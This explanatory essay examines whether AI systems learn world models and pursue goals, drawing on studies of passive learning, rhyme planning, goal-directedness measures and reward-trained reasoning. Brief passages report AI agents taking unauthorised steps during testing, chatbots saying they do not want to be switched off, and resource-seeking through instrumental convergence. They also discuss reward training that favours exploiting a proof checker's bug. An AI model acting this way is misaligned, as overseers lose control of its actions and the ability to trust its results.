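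Acting doesn't reveal every cause either. Richens and colleagues show that an agent could achieve every goal in a world without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other, but it would need to know this to adapt if the world itself changed. They cite earlier work by Richens and Everitt showing that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model.

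### Learning how to experiment

A reader can also learn from a notebook how to run an experiment. Lampinen and colleagues studied this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They built small artificial worlds in which some variables affected others. They also built an expert program that changed variables to find out which affected which, then used this knowledge to reach a goal. They trained the learner only to imitate records of the expert, so during training it never experimented or received the results of its own choices.

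The researchers then let the learner act in worlds with causal links that had never appeared in its training data. It experimented, found the new links and used them. If it had only memorised which variables usually mattered, it should have failed. In more complicated worlds, verbal explanations in the records helped learners to do the same. Language models that had learned only to predict text could also pick up such strategies from a few examples that included explanations and reasoning.

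The learner had passively learned how to find the new links, but it still had to act to discover them. The experiment therefore counts against the view that a system must act before it can learn how to investigate. It also supports the view that some facts can be learned only by intervening. Lampinen and colleagues warned that their worlds were simplified, and that it was unclear how well the approach would work without those simplifications. They expected systems with some training in acting to be more robust than purely passive ones, since active learning is often more effective in people, animals and machines.

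### The kitten carousel

A famous earlier experiment with animals compared a learner that chooses its actions with one that receives the same experience without choosing. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark except for training sessions, most of which took place in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked around a striped cylinder in a harness, and its movements drove a small gondola that carried the other kitten along a matching path. Eight of the pairs had seen no light before they entered the carousel, and they spent three hours a day in it.

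Both kittens in a pair therefore saw much the same things, but only one controlled what it saw. Held and Hein then tested whether each kitten would stretch out its paws when lowered toward a table and blink when an object moved quickly toward its face. They also placed it on a bridge with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked behaved normally and stepped down on the shallow side. The kittens that had ridden did not reliably put out their paws or blink, and they stepped down on the deep side about as often as the shallow one.

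This is good evidence that kittens have to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. A kitten that rides never finds out how the view changes when it takes a step, because its steps don't change the view. The evidence is weaker on what a kitten can learn about the world in general. All the tests depended on what the kittens did, so a kitten that saw the drop but hadn't connected sight with stepping would have failed. The riders might also have paid less attention to the stripes, which had nothing to do with what they did.

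After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, the riders behaved normally. They may have learned a good deal while riding and needed only to connect it with their own movements. But two days is a lot of practice for a kitten, so they may instead have learned everything during those two days. Engineers can more easily tell what a machine learned at each stage, because they can decide exactly what data it receives.

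### From video to a robot arm

Researchers at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a system they introduced in 2025, in two stages. In the first, they used more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each video and trained the system to predict an abstract description of what was missing. It did not have to predict every pixel, so it could ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves.

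In the second stage, the researchers kept what the system had learned from video and trained an additional network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The recordings included the arms' movements, so the network could learn to predict how a scene would change after a given movement. The first stage had used about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot recordings.

The researchers then used the system to control robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed to the recordings. They gave it a picture of the desired result. The system predicted the result of various sequences of movements and chose the sequence whose predicted result was closest to the picture. After making the first movement, it observed the scene again and made a new plan. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 percent of attempts, depending on the object.

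The system never controlled an arm during training. People steered the arms in the recordings, so even the second stage was passive learning. Its success shows that a machine can learn enough from people's actions to act usefully itself, at least in simple tasks. It also shows that a world model can exist before anyone gives it a goal, since the system could use the same predictions for whichever goal picture the researchers supplied.

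The tasks were very limited. The researchers also supplied pictures of intermediate stages for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, and the system was sensitive to the camera's position. A person who had never used a robot arm might do much better after a minute's practice, but they would have spent years using their own arms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of acting.

### Do good predictions require a coherent model?

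V-JEPA 2 learned from camera recordings. Language models learn from sequences of words, and Sutton doubts that these can teach them what would happen in the world. Researchers have tested this with smaller networks of the same kind, in settings where they know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal next moves without being told the rules or shown a board. They then trained a second, small network to work out where the pieces were from the first network's internal activity, which it did with high accuracy. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the first network's predictions usually changed to moves that were legal in the new position.

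Richens and colleagues note that when researchers train a decoder to find a world model in a network, it may be unclear whether the model is in the network or the decoder. The second part of the experiment addressed this problem by altering the network's activity, which showed that the network used its representation of the board to make predictions.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained a much less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City, and the networks proposed legal turns almost every time. To test whether this meant the networks had learned the street map, the researchers compared pairs of routes that end at the same junction, on rides with the same destination. Exactly the same directions can follow both routes, so a network that accepts a turn after one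 and rejects it after the other does not track the taxi's location consistently.

The networks often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. Because of such errors, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds when the researchers added detours only 1 percent of the time.

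Networks trained on random routes did better than those trained on efficient ones. A taxi driver's shortest route seldom shows what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random wandering eventually covers almost everywhere. Tossing a coin gave the child with the barometer a similar advantage. Neither kind of network chose the routes it learned from, so the difference between them came from the variety of actions in their data, not from acting.

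In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on them. If the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, the second task should have been easy. But the forces it predicted fit a nonsensical law that changed depending on which solar systems the researchers examined. The network had apparently learned to predict orbits without learning what produces them.

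These failures show that we can't infer a coherent world model from accurate predictions on familiar data. A network that predicts the next turn resembles the short-sighted agents in the theorem by Richens and colleagues. It can do very well while confusing two junctions, as long as the confusion rarely affects which turn comes next. Testing a network on detours, or on forces as well as positions, exposes errors like this.

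But the failures are weaker support for the learning claim than they may seem. The Othello network was just as passive as the others, yet it learned a usable model of the board. An agent with too narrow a range of goals could also develop a poor model, however much it acted. The results still mean that Sutton and Patel can't settle their disagreement by citing how well language models predict text.

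### What the recordings owe to action

Most of the passive learners in these experiments depended on someone who had acted. Taxi directions record which turns are possible because a driver, real or simulated, took them. The robot recordings exist because people steered the arms, and the expert in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment had to test the variables before a learner could imitate it. V-JEPA 2 would have learned very little from a million hours of video of blank walls. Even ordinary video is informative partly because people decide where to point the camera and often film someone cooking or building something.

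Acting also lets a system learn from far fewer observations than it would need if it only had recordings. Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,000 settings and works only above a certain one. Someone who can turn the dial can start in the middle, see whether the machine works, and keep halving the remaining range. Seven tries will narrow it to about eight settings. Doing as well from records of randomly chosen settings would take about 250 records, on average.

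If the records came from a person who had searched for the same setting by halving the range, seven records would again be enough. But if nobody has tried that kind of machine, there are no records, so someone or something has to turn the dial.

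## Do language models pursue outcomes?

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, then increasingly learn from the results of their own actions. Researchers can examine a model after either stage, so language models are the closest thing we have to a system that learned to predict before anyone trained it to achieve anything.

### What next-token training rewards

A base model is a language model that has been through only the first stage of training. In that stage, it receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is log₂(1/p), the score used earlier for rain forecasts, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce such penalties.

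If a passage begins "The storm reached the coast at" and continues with "dawn", a model that gave "dawn" a probability of one in eight receives a penalty of 3 bits. The rest of the story might have been easier to predict if the storm had arrived at noon, but giving "noon" a higher probability doesn't change the text and only increases the penalty for "dawn". This stage of training therefore never rewards a prediction for its effect on what happens next, which is why Sutton denies that predicting tokens is a goal.

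A model may still prepare for later tokens. It can reuse the internal activity it produces at each token when it predicts later ones. Training reduces the total prediction error across the whole passage, so it can strengthen a calculation at the third token because the result improved a prediction at the thirtieth.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested how much of this preparation takes place. The paper calls it pre-caching and contrasts it with breadcrumbs, meaning information that a model computes for the next token and that happens to be useful later. For example, working out who is speaking in a dialogue helps a model predict both the next word and words in the following sentence. To separate the two, Wu, Morris and Levine trained "myopic" models, in which the penalty for a later token could not change how the model processed earlier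 ones. A myopic model can still find breadcrumbs, but it can't learn to pre-cache.

They first built an artificial task that required preparation. At each position in a sequence, a small network received a number and usually had to repeat it, but 1 percent of the time it had to do a calculation on each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. The network was too small to do all ten calculations at once. The normal network did each calculation as the number arrived, even though there was about a 90 percent chance that it would never need the result. Its error was 0.096, while the myopic network's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero.

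With ordinary English, preparation mattered much less. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, both normally and myopically. Its average penalty (on a different scale from the one above) was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token scored 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94 percent of the benefit that the normally trained model got from seeing earlier text. The advantage of normal training grew with model size in tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

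Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another reason why a model may compute something it doesn't need yet. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a calculation learned because it is useful at one position will also run at others. They applied this to networks that learn Othello from lists of moves. Predicting the next move doesn't directly train the network to represent squares that don't affect the next legal move, so the network learned about those squares only through later predictions and shared parameters. This may explain why the representations of the board that researchers find inside such networks are unreliable for some squares. It also means that finding information about the future inside a model is not enough to show that the model is planning.

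### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a better test, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with an earlier one and the words before it have to lead up to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had guessed that Claude wrote verse word by word without much forethought. In 2025 its researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

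The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular words or ideas. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they activated a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model wrote a line that ended in "green". Across 25 other poems, 70 percent of the model's lines ended with the word whose feature the researchers had activated.

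When the researchers changed the word the model had planned for the end of a line, the rest of the line changed too. The comparison "like a" leads naturally to an animal, and the model dropped it when the line had to end in "habit". Its behaviour was organised around an outcome several words away and changed when that outcome did. That is a good part of having a goal, though this one lasted for only a line. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

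Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that this evidence came from a few examples and a private model that outsiders can't examine. They studied 23 open models, including base models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For pairs of rhyming sounds, they calculated the average difference in a model's activity between lines ending in one sound and lines ending in the other. Adding this difference at the end of a first line usually made the model rhyme with the second sound instead.

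The researchers also checked whether the words in the middle of a line prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the last word of each couplet's second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first. The model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it. The researchers found something similar in answers to questions. When they pushed a model toward a noun that begins with a consonant, it became more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. The effects were stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, but they also appeared in base models, so some planning of this kind can develop from prediction alone.

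It is less clear how much of this is a stored plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activity of larger models at the line break. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme much, in up to 63 percent of attempts. The other models kept referring back to the last word of the first line, which they could do without having chosen a rhyme in advance. Maar and colleagues made many of their changes at that same word, which may have had much the same effect as replacing the word itself. Their test with the deleted first line avoids this problem because it examines the line that the model wrote.

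Most look-ahead is also short. Ma and Rui found that, in ordinary prose, a simple decoder predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a table of word frequencies did. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the text before it. Some Qwen-3 models met this definition when they represented "accountant" and therefore wrote "an", but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. How far a network looks ahead also depends on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that networks trained on sequences from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths prepared for much later ones.

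### Whose goals are they?

People write with purposes, so a system that predicts their writing well has to keep track of those purposes. If a thief in a story hears footsteps, what he does next depends on whether he wants to escape or be caught. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that language models infer the beliefs and goals of whoever is likely to have produced the text so far, and use them to predict what that person would write next. A model may therefore represent a goal without having it, as a biographer does.

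The pseudonymous writer janus developed a related view in *Simulators* (2022), in which a base model is like the laws of physics and the characters in its text are like the things those laws govern. A physical system can contain people with opposing goals even though those laws have no goals. Similarly, a base model can continue a story in which a detective hunts a thief who is trying to escape. If we took Dennett's intentional stance toward the model and assumed that it wanted the thief caught, we would predict the detective's lines well and the thief's badly. We would predict both characters' lines well if we took that stance toward each character instead.

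*Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, compares a chatbot to an actor. In one example, the chatbot plays twenty questions and is supposed to think of an object for the user to guess. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the response, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. The chatbot was consistent with many possible players and never settled on one object. When a chatbot says it doesn't want to be switched off, Shanahan and colleagues think it is playing a character who would say that.

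The comparison with human actors is imperfect because actors also have aims of their own. The actor playing Romeo doesn't want to marry Juliet, but he does want to get through the performance and be paid. A base model may have no such aims. The best candidate is accurate prediction, since training produced the model by reducing its prediction errors. But, as Sutton pointed out, nothing corrects the model's predictions once it is in use. Describing it as still aiming at likely text adds little to an account of how it works.

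Whether the goals belong to the character or to no one depends on what we mean by a goal. Behaviour can be organised around an outcome without anyone having a stake in it, as with the thermostat. By that standard, a model continuing the thief's story contains a process directed at escape while the thief is in the story. The process belongs to the model together with its text, and it ends when someone supplies a different text. It has effects only in the story, unless someone connects the model to other software. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a chatbot merely playing a character determined to survive could still do real harm if it could send emails.

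### What reward training changes

After the first stage, developers usually train a model to answer as a helpful assistant, which gives it one character that it plays much more consistently than the others. Increasingly, they then use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. For example, a model might read a program, run a command, see an error message, edit a line and run the program again. If the program works at the end, the model receives a reward, and the training makes the choices it made along the way more likely in future.

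Reward training differs from next-token training even when the model produces the same kinds of text. It favours actions that worked, however often people took them. Suppose programmers can fix a certain fault directly, which works 30 percent of the time, or run a diagnostic program first, which raises the chance to 80 percent. In the recorded text, they run the diagnostic one time in five. A model that predicts these records as well as possible gives the diagnostic a probability of 20 percent. If it acts on its predictions, it will reproduce what the programmers did, running the diagnostic one time in five and fixing the fault 40 percent of the time. Reward training makes it run the diagnostic more and more often, until its success rate approaches 80 percent.

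Sutton's objection doesn't apply to this second kind of training, because the model's choices now affect what it observes next and whether it succeeds. Reward training selects behaviour by its results, though researchers disagree about whether it also adds reasoning ability.

If training has rewarded a language model for running diagnostics after error messages, we still can't tell what it has learned. It may have learned that diagnostics reveal faults, and run one because it has been asked for a working program. Or reward may only have strengthened a link between error messages and diagnostics, so that the model runs them even when nobody needs the program any more. Psychologists had the same difficulty explaining why a trained rat presses a lever.

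### How to measure goal-directedness

Several researchers have tried to replace the question of whether a system has a goal with a measurement. MacDermott and colleagues defined one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It asks how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among k options, we can write it in bits as follows:

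MEG = max over β of Σ π(a) log₂[k p(a)], where p(a) is proportional to 2^(βU(a))

- π(a) is how often the system actually chooses option a.
- U(a) is how well option a serves the goal.
- p(a) is how often an imagined agent with that goal would choose option a.
- β sets how reliably the imagined agent pursues the goal, and we choose the value that fits the system best.

A robot might have four doors to choose from, one of which leads to its charger. If it opens the charger door 85 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent, its score for the goal of reaching the charger is 0.85 × log₂(4 × 0.85) + 0.15 × log₂(4 × 0.05), or about 1.15 bits. A robot that always opened the charger door would score 2 bits, and one that chose at random would score zero.

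This measure avoids the problem that any behaviour maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues let the researcher define possible goals in terms of the state of the world, leaving out the system's own actions, so a robot gets no credit for the goal of doing whatever it did. The same restriction clarifies the argument over prediction, in which Sutton and Patel were in effect using different lists of what a goal can be about. A base model scores zero if goals can concern only which tokens arrive during training, because it can't influence them and assuming that it prefers certain tokens doesn't help to predict its guesses. It can score highly if goals can concern whether its guesses match those tokens.

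In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for a measure that was easier to compute. They asked whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many simple goals that reward only a few situations. Like MacDermott and colleagues, they ran their tests in small artificial worlds.

Both approaches can mistake a lack of skill for a lack of purpose. If the robot can't tell the doors apart, it will score zero however its designers have organised it to seek the charger. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to correct for this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

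GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random choices, and R* is the result the researchers would expect if the model fully used the abilities it has shown on separate, smaller tasks. A score of 1 means the model fully used these abilities, even if it did the task badly.

### Building towers

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the three, four or five blocks available. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. Averaging four measurements of an 8-centimetre block would reduce the typical error from 0.8 to 0.4 centimetres. In a separate task, the researchers asked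 each model only to estimate the height of one block, which showed how accurate it could be.

In a hypothetical case, two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model's estimates were good enough for an average of 17 centimetres but its towers averaged 16.6, its score would be (16.6 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.8. Most models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and the researchers could not be sure that these two models fell short on the tasks that involved measuring.

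The models fell short mainly because they stopped measuring too soon. Every model measured a block fewer times when estimating its height was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more. The length of the conversation didn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers led Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task on their own.

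Other tasks tested whether a model would carry on despite setbacks. In one, each action had a 20 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, and an extract from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. In another, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the scores measure something fairly stable about each model.

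A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they point out that developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be doing what that training rewarded, much as an animal saves energy while foraging. The method also assumes that a model makes a full effort on the smaller tasks. If it doesn't, R* is too low and the score too high. The tests covered only models from early 2025, in a single kind of artificial world.

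Later work examines models' internal activity as well as their behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in surroundings that had been changed without altering the task's difficulty. The agent performed well despite these changes and on tasks that required it to reach another goal first. It did worse on harder tasks, and goal-like cues unrelated to the task affected its behaviour. The study also tested whether information about the goal could be decoded from the agent's internal activity before and after it reasoned. Such tests help show whether the agent represents the goal, but the rhyme experiments are a reminder that a model can contain information without using it.

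### Staying with a long task

Long tasks provide a different kind of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. In March 2025, its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes. Its estimates for the leading models of 2026 are many hours.

Long tasks are hard to finish without recovering from mistakes. If every step had a 97 percent chance of success and a single error ruined the work, a model would complete a 20-step task about 54 percent of the time, but a 100-step task only about 5 percent of the time. A model that finishes long tasks must therefore make very few errors or notice and correct them. Correcting them means working toward the same outcome as circumstances change, which distinguishes pursuing a goal from carrying out a fixed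 sequence of movements.

METR's figures measure how long a task takes a person, and a model may take much less time. Most of the tasks have a clear result that a computer can check, so they are tidier than much of people's work. METR also considers its longest estimates unreliable with its current tasks. The figures may rise because models have become more persistent, because they know more about programming, or both.

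Somebody assigned the outcomes in METR's tasks. In 2026, AI agents under test also took steps toward an outcome that nobody had authorised. An agent can do this without a goal of its own, because an unapproved step may still serve the goal it was given.

### Would a language model pass the rat's test?

Adams and Dickinson showed that a rat presses a lever less once it has learned to dislike the food, even though it gets no food during the test. None of these experiments on language models repeats quite that test. In the rhyme experiments, the researchers altered the model's representation of the outcome itself. This is like replacing a rat's expectation of sugar with an expectation of grain while it stands at the lever. If the rat then went elsewhere, we would know that its expectation guided its movements, but not that they depended on how much it valued the food.

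Everitt and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash measure blocks and build a tall tower from them. When they told it that its answer didn't matter and asked "why bother", its towers got worse, especially with five blocks. Its towers improved when the prompt was encouraging. So the model's effort depended to some degree on what the prompt said about the value of the result. But the model had learned from human writing, in which careless work often follows discouraging remarks. It may have been imitating a discouraged person without comparing the value of a tall tower with the trouble of measuring. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its abilities.

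*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store and maintain information about those goals. A devaluation experiment would be one way to do this. Researchers could reward a model for using one tool to fetch weather records and another to fetch tide tables. In separate training that mentioned neither tool, they could teach it that the weather records were false and useless. They would then let it choose between the tools without showing it what either one returned. A second group of models would learn that the tide tables were false, to test whether bad news simply makes a model less active.

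If each group avoided the tool for the worthless records from the very first choice, the models would have combined two things they had learned separately, as the rats did. Telling a model in its prompt that the records were useless would be a weaker test, because the model might treat the remark as an instruction to stop using the tool. The researchers could also disconnect a tool from its records, tell the model they had done so, and see whether it still used the tool.

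A model that passed this test would be choosing actions for their expected outcomes, by the standard psychologists apply to rats. The people who trained the model would still have given the records their value, whereas the rat wanted food without being trained to. If a model kept fetching the false records after long reward training, its behaviour would be more like a habit, however skilfully it used the tool.

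## Does hard reasoning require aims?

Proving a new theorem is much harder than choosing between two tools, and nobody can list the useful steps in advance. According to the reasoning claim, solving such a problem means searching for steps that lead to the result, so the thinking is itself goal-directed.

Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the rules allow 20 moves at each step. There are then 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need almost four months to go through them all. For a 20-step proof, the computer would need more than three trillion years.

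A reasoner that considered only the three most promising moves at each of ten steps would have 59,049 sequences to check, which would take the same computer a fraction of a second. Even if the right move was among those three only 90 percent of the time, the reasoner would find the proof about 35 percent of the time. To solve hard problems, a reasoner has to judge which steps are worth pursuing.

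Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argues that strong problem-solving of any kind is a search for actions that produce a particular outcome. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who also works on AI safety, similarly argues that a mind can discover something new only if it chooses which thoughts to pursue by how valuable it expects them to be. For example, a stuck mathematician may try a special case, draw a diagram or abandon the approach, and nobody can tell her beforehand which will work.

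In principle, a system could find proofs without aiming at them. A program that listed every valid proof in order of length would eventually prove every provable theorem. But it would take far too long to reach most of the interesting ones, so the claim that hard reasoning requires aims is best understood as a claim about what is practical.

The judgment about which step to take could also be just a prediction. "This approach will lead to a proof" is true or false, and a system could learn to estimate its probability from records of earlier attempts, much as the weather program estimates the chance of rain. A model that only predicts what a mathematician would write next will tend to favour useful steps, because mathematicians mostly take useful steps. The system gains an aim when something uses these estimates to decide what to try, and a few lines of code that always continue the most promising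 attempt would be enough. The whole program then has a goal in the sense used so far, since it tries another route to the same proof when one is blocked, like James's frog under the jar.

### What does reward add to reasoning?

If hard reasoning requires choosing thoughts by their results, we might expect a language model trained only to predict text to be unable to solve problems that a reward-trained model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of a given number of attempts was correct.

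One comparison used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, and 821 difficult mathematics problems that were not in the reward training:

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of reward training | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reward training nearly tripled the model's success on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model did better. Another reward-trained version of the same model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), while the base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in programming and in problems with pictures. They concluded that current reward training makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already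 produce, without giving them new ways to reason.

Part of the explanation is that reward can strengthen only what a model tries. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts. If the training program samples eight attempts, there is a 92 percent chance that all of them will fail. The model then learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, because a common training method scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every reward is zero, every score is zero too. But with 256 attempts at the same problem, the base model has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that reward training loses solutions mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves.

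The base model's result counts against the strong version of the reasoning claim. With 10¹³ possible sequences, 256 random attempts would almost certainly all fail, so a model that often succeeds within 256 must pick steps far better than chance would. It learned this by predicting what people wrote, although many of those people were trying to solve problems.

However, a base model that produces one correct solution and 255 wrong ones has not solved the problem in the usual sense, because it has not identified the correct one. In the experiment, the researchers' marking program identified it by comparing each answer with the known answer. The model and the program together carried out a search with an aim, even if the model had no aim of its own.

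### Were the solutions already there?

A model can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest problems the models had solved in one set of school mathematics questions, and found that the base model had given at least one sound solution to 24 of 25. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion from a larger comparison. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a reward-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

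Wen and colleagues argue that rewarding right answers can improve a language model's reasoning even though the marking program checks only the answer. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 80 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 30 percent of the time, training that rewards right answers will favour sound reasoning on average. But they used another language model to judge most of the reasoning, and it sometimes made mistakes. The improvement was also less clear on easier problems, and they found none on a set that included many physics questions.

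The best evidence that a model can learn something new from reward comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a programming language for puzzles about a factory that sorts robots by the colours on their tapes. Their starting model, already trained to follow instructions, failed every puzzle in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help, because there were none to reward. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. Then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

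Sun and colleagues conclude that reward training can either sharpen existing abilities or produce new ones, depending on the problems and how researchers set up the rewards. In their experiment, the model needed a series of smaller targets before it could reach the larger one. Their trained models still did badly on problems that required a completely different kind of solution.

Examples can also help a model get started. Cai and colleagues gave models worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what they could solve, then trained them with rewards, and repeated this for three rounds. The share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reward training made almost no difference. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a model can acquire new ways to reason by learning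 from a stronger model's solutions. So some of the new ability probably came from imitating the worked solutions.

Researchers also disagree about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reward-trained models solved puzzles that required arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, reward training taught models to solve longer chains of problems if their earlier training had included some short chains, but brought no improvement if that training had included only the separate problems.

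### A few decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that make a reward-trained model better. They had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and replaced its first choice of token with the reward-trained model's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions.

| Method | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
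| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model's own first choice where the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Reward-trained model's choice where the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model alone | 19.3% |

In both methods that depended on disagreements, the solutions also began with "Alright". The small number of borrowed tokens is a little misleading, because each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. With them, its solutions became almost twice as long. Still, the experiment suggests that the base model could already carry out most of the steps and that reward mainly improved a few decisions about how to proceed, which is close to what we would expect from Byrnes's argument. But the effect of "Alright" suggests that some of the improvement came from putting the model into a more careful style of writing.

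The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models with longer reward training.

### From the proof to the world

Finding a valid proof is an aim inside a problem, while getting the proof accepted by a journal is an aim about the world, because editors and referees must approve it. If the journal closed, a system with only the first aim would carry on as before, but a system with the second would look for another journal.

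A program that can only choose among 20 moves in a proof can't email a referee, however well it searches. Several changes could bring the world into its search:

- Its options could include sending messages, running other programs or using money.
- It could learn how the computer it runs on and the people around it affect its chance of success.
- Its training could reward a result in the world, such as acceptance by a referee, so that flattery might pay as well as a good argument.

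The first two changes could make a system act on the world even if its only goal were a proof. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of finding the proof on its present computer and a 60 percent chance with ten more. If it can request computers and ranks its options only by the chance of a proof, it will request them, whether or not it values computers for their own sake. Resources and continued existence are useful for a wide range of final goals, so systems with very different goals may seek the same things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence.

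The third change can happen by accident. Even an automatic proof checker is a real program that may have a bug. Training that rewards whatever the checker accepts could then favour a system that exploits the bug over one that finds valid proofs.

Those who agree with Yudkowsky can reply that the most valuable problems don't come with a fixed list of 20 moves. Someone who wants to cure a disease has to decide which experiments to run, whom to hire and how to pay for the work. A system that solved this problem from start to finish would have to search among actions in the world. This is a good reason to expect some useful systems to have aims about the world. But a system could do only part of the work, such as predicting which molecules will bind to a protein, and leave the other decisions to people. Whether engineers can keep a powerful system to that kind of work is a separate design question.

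### Do consistent choices imply a goal?

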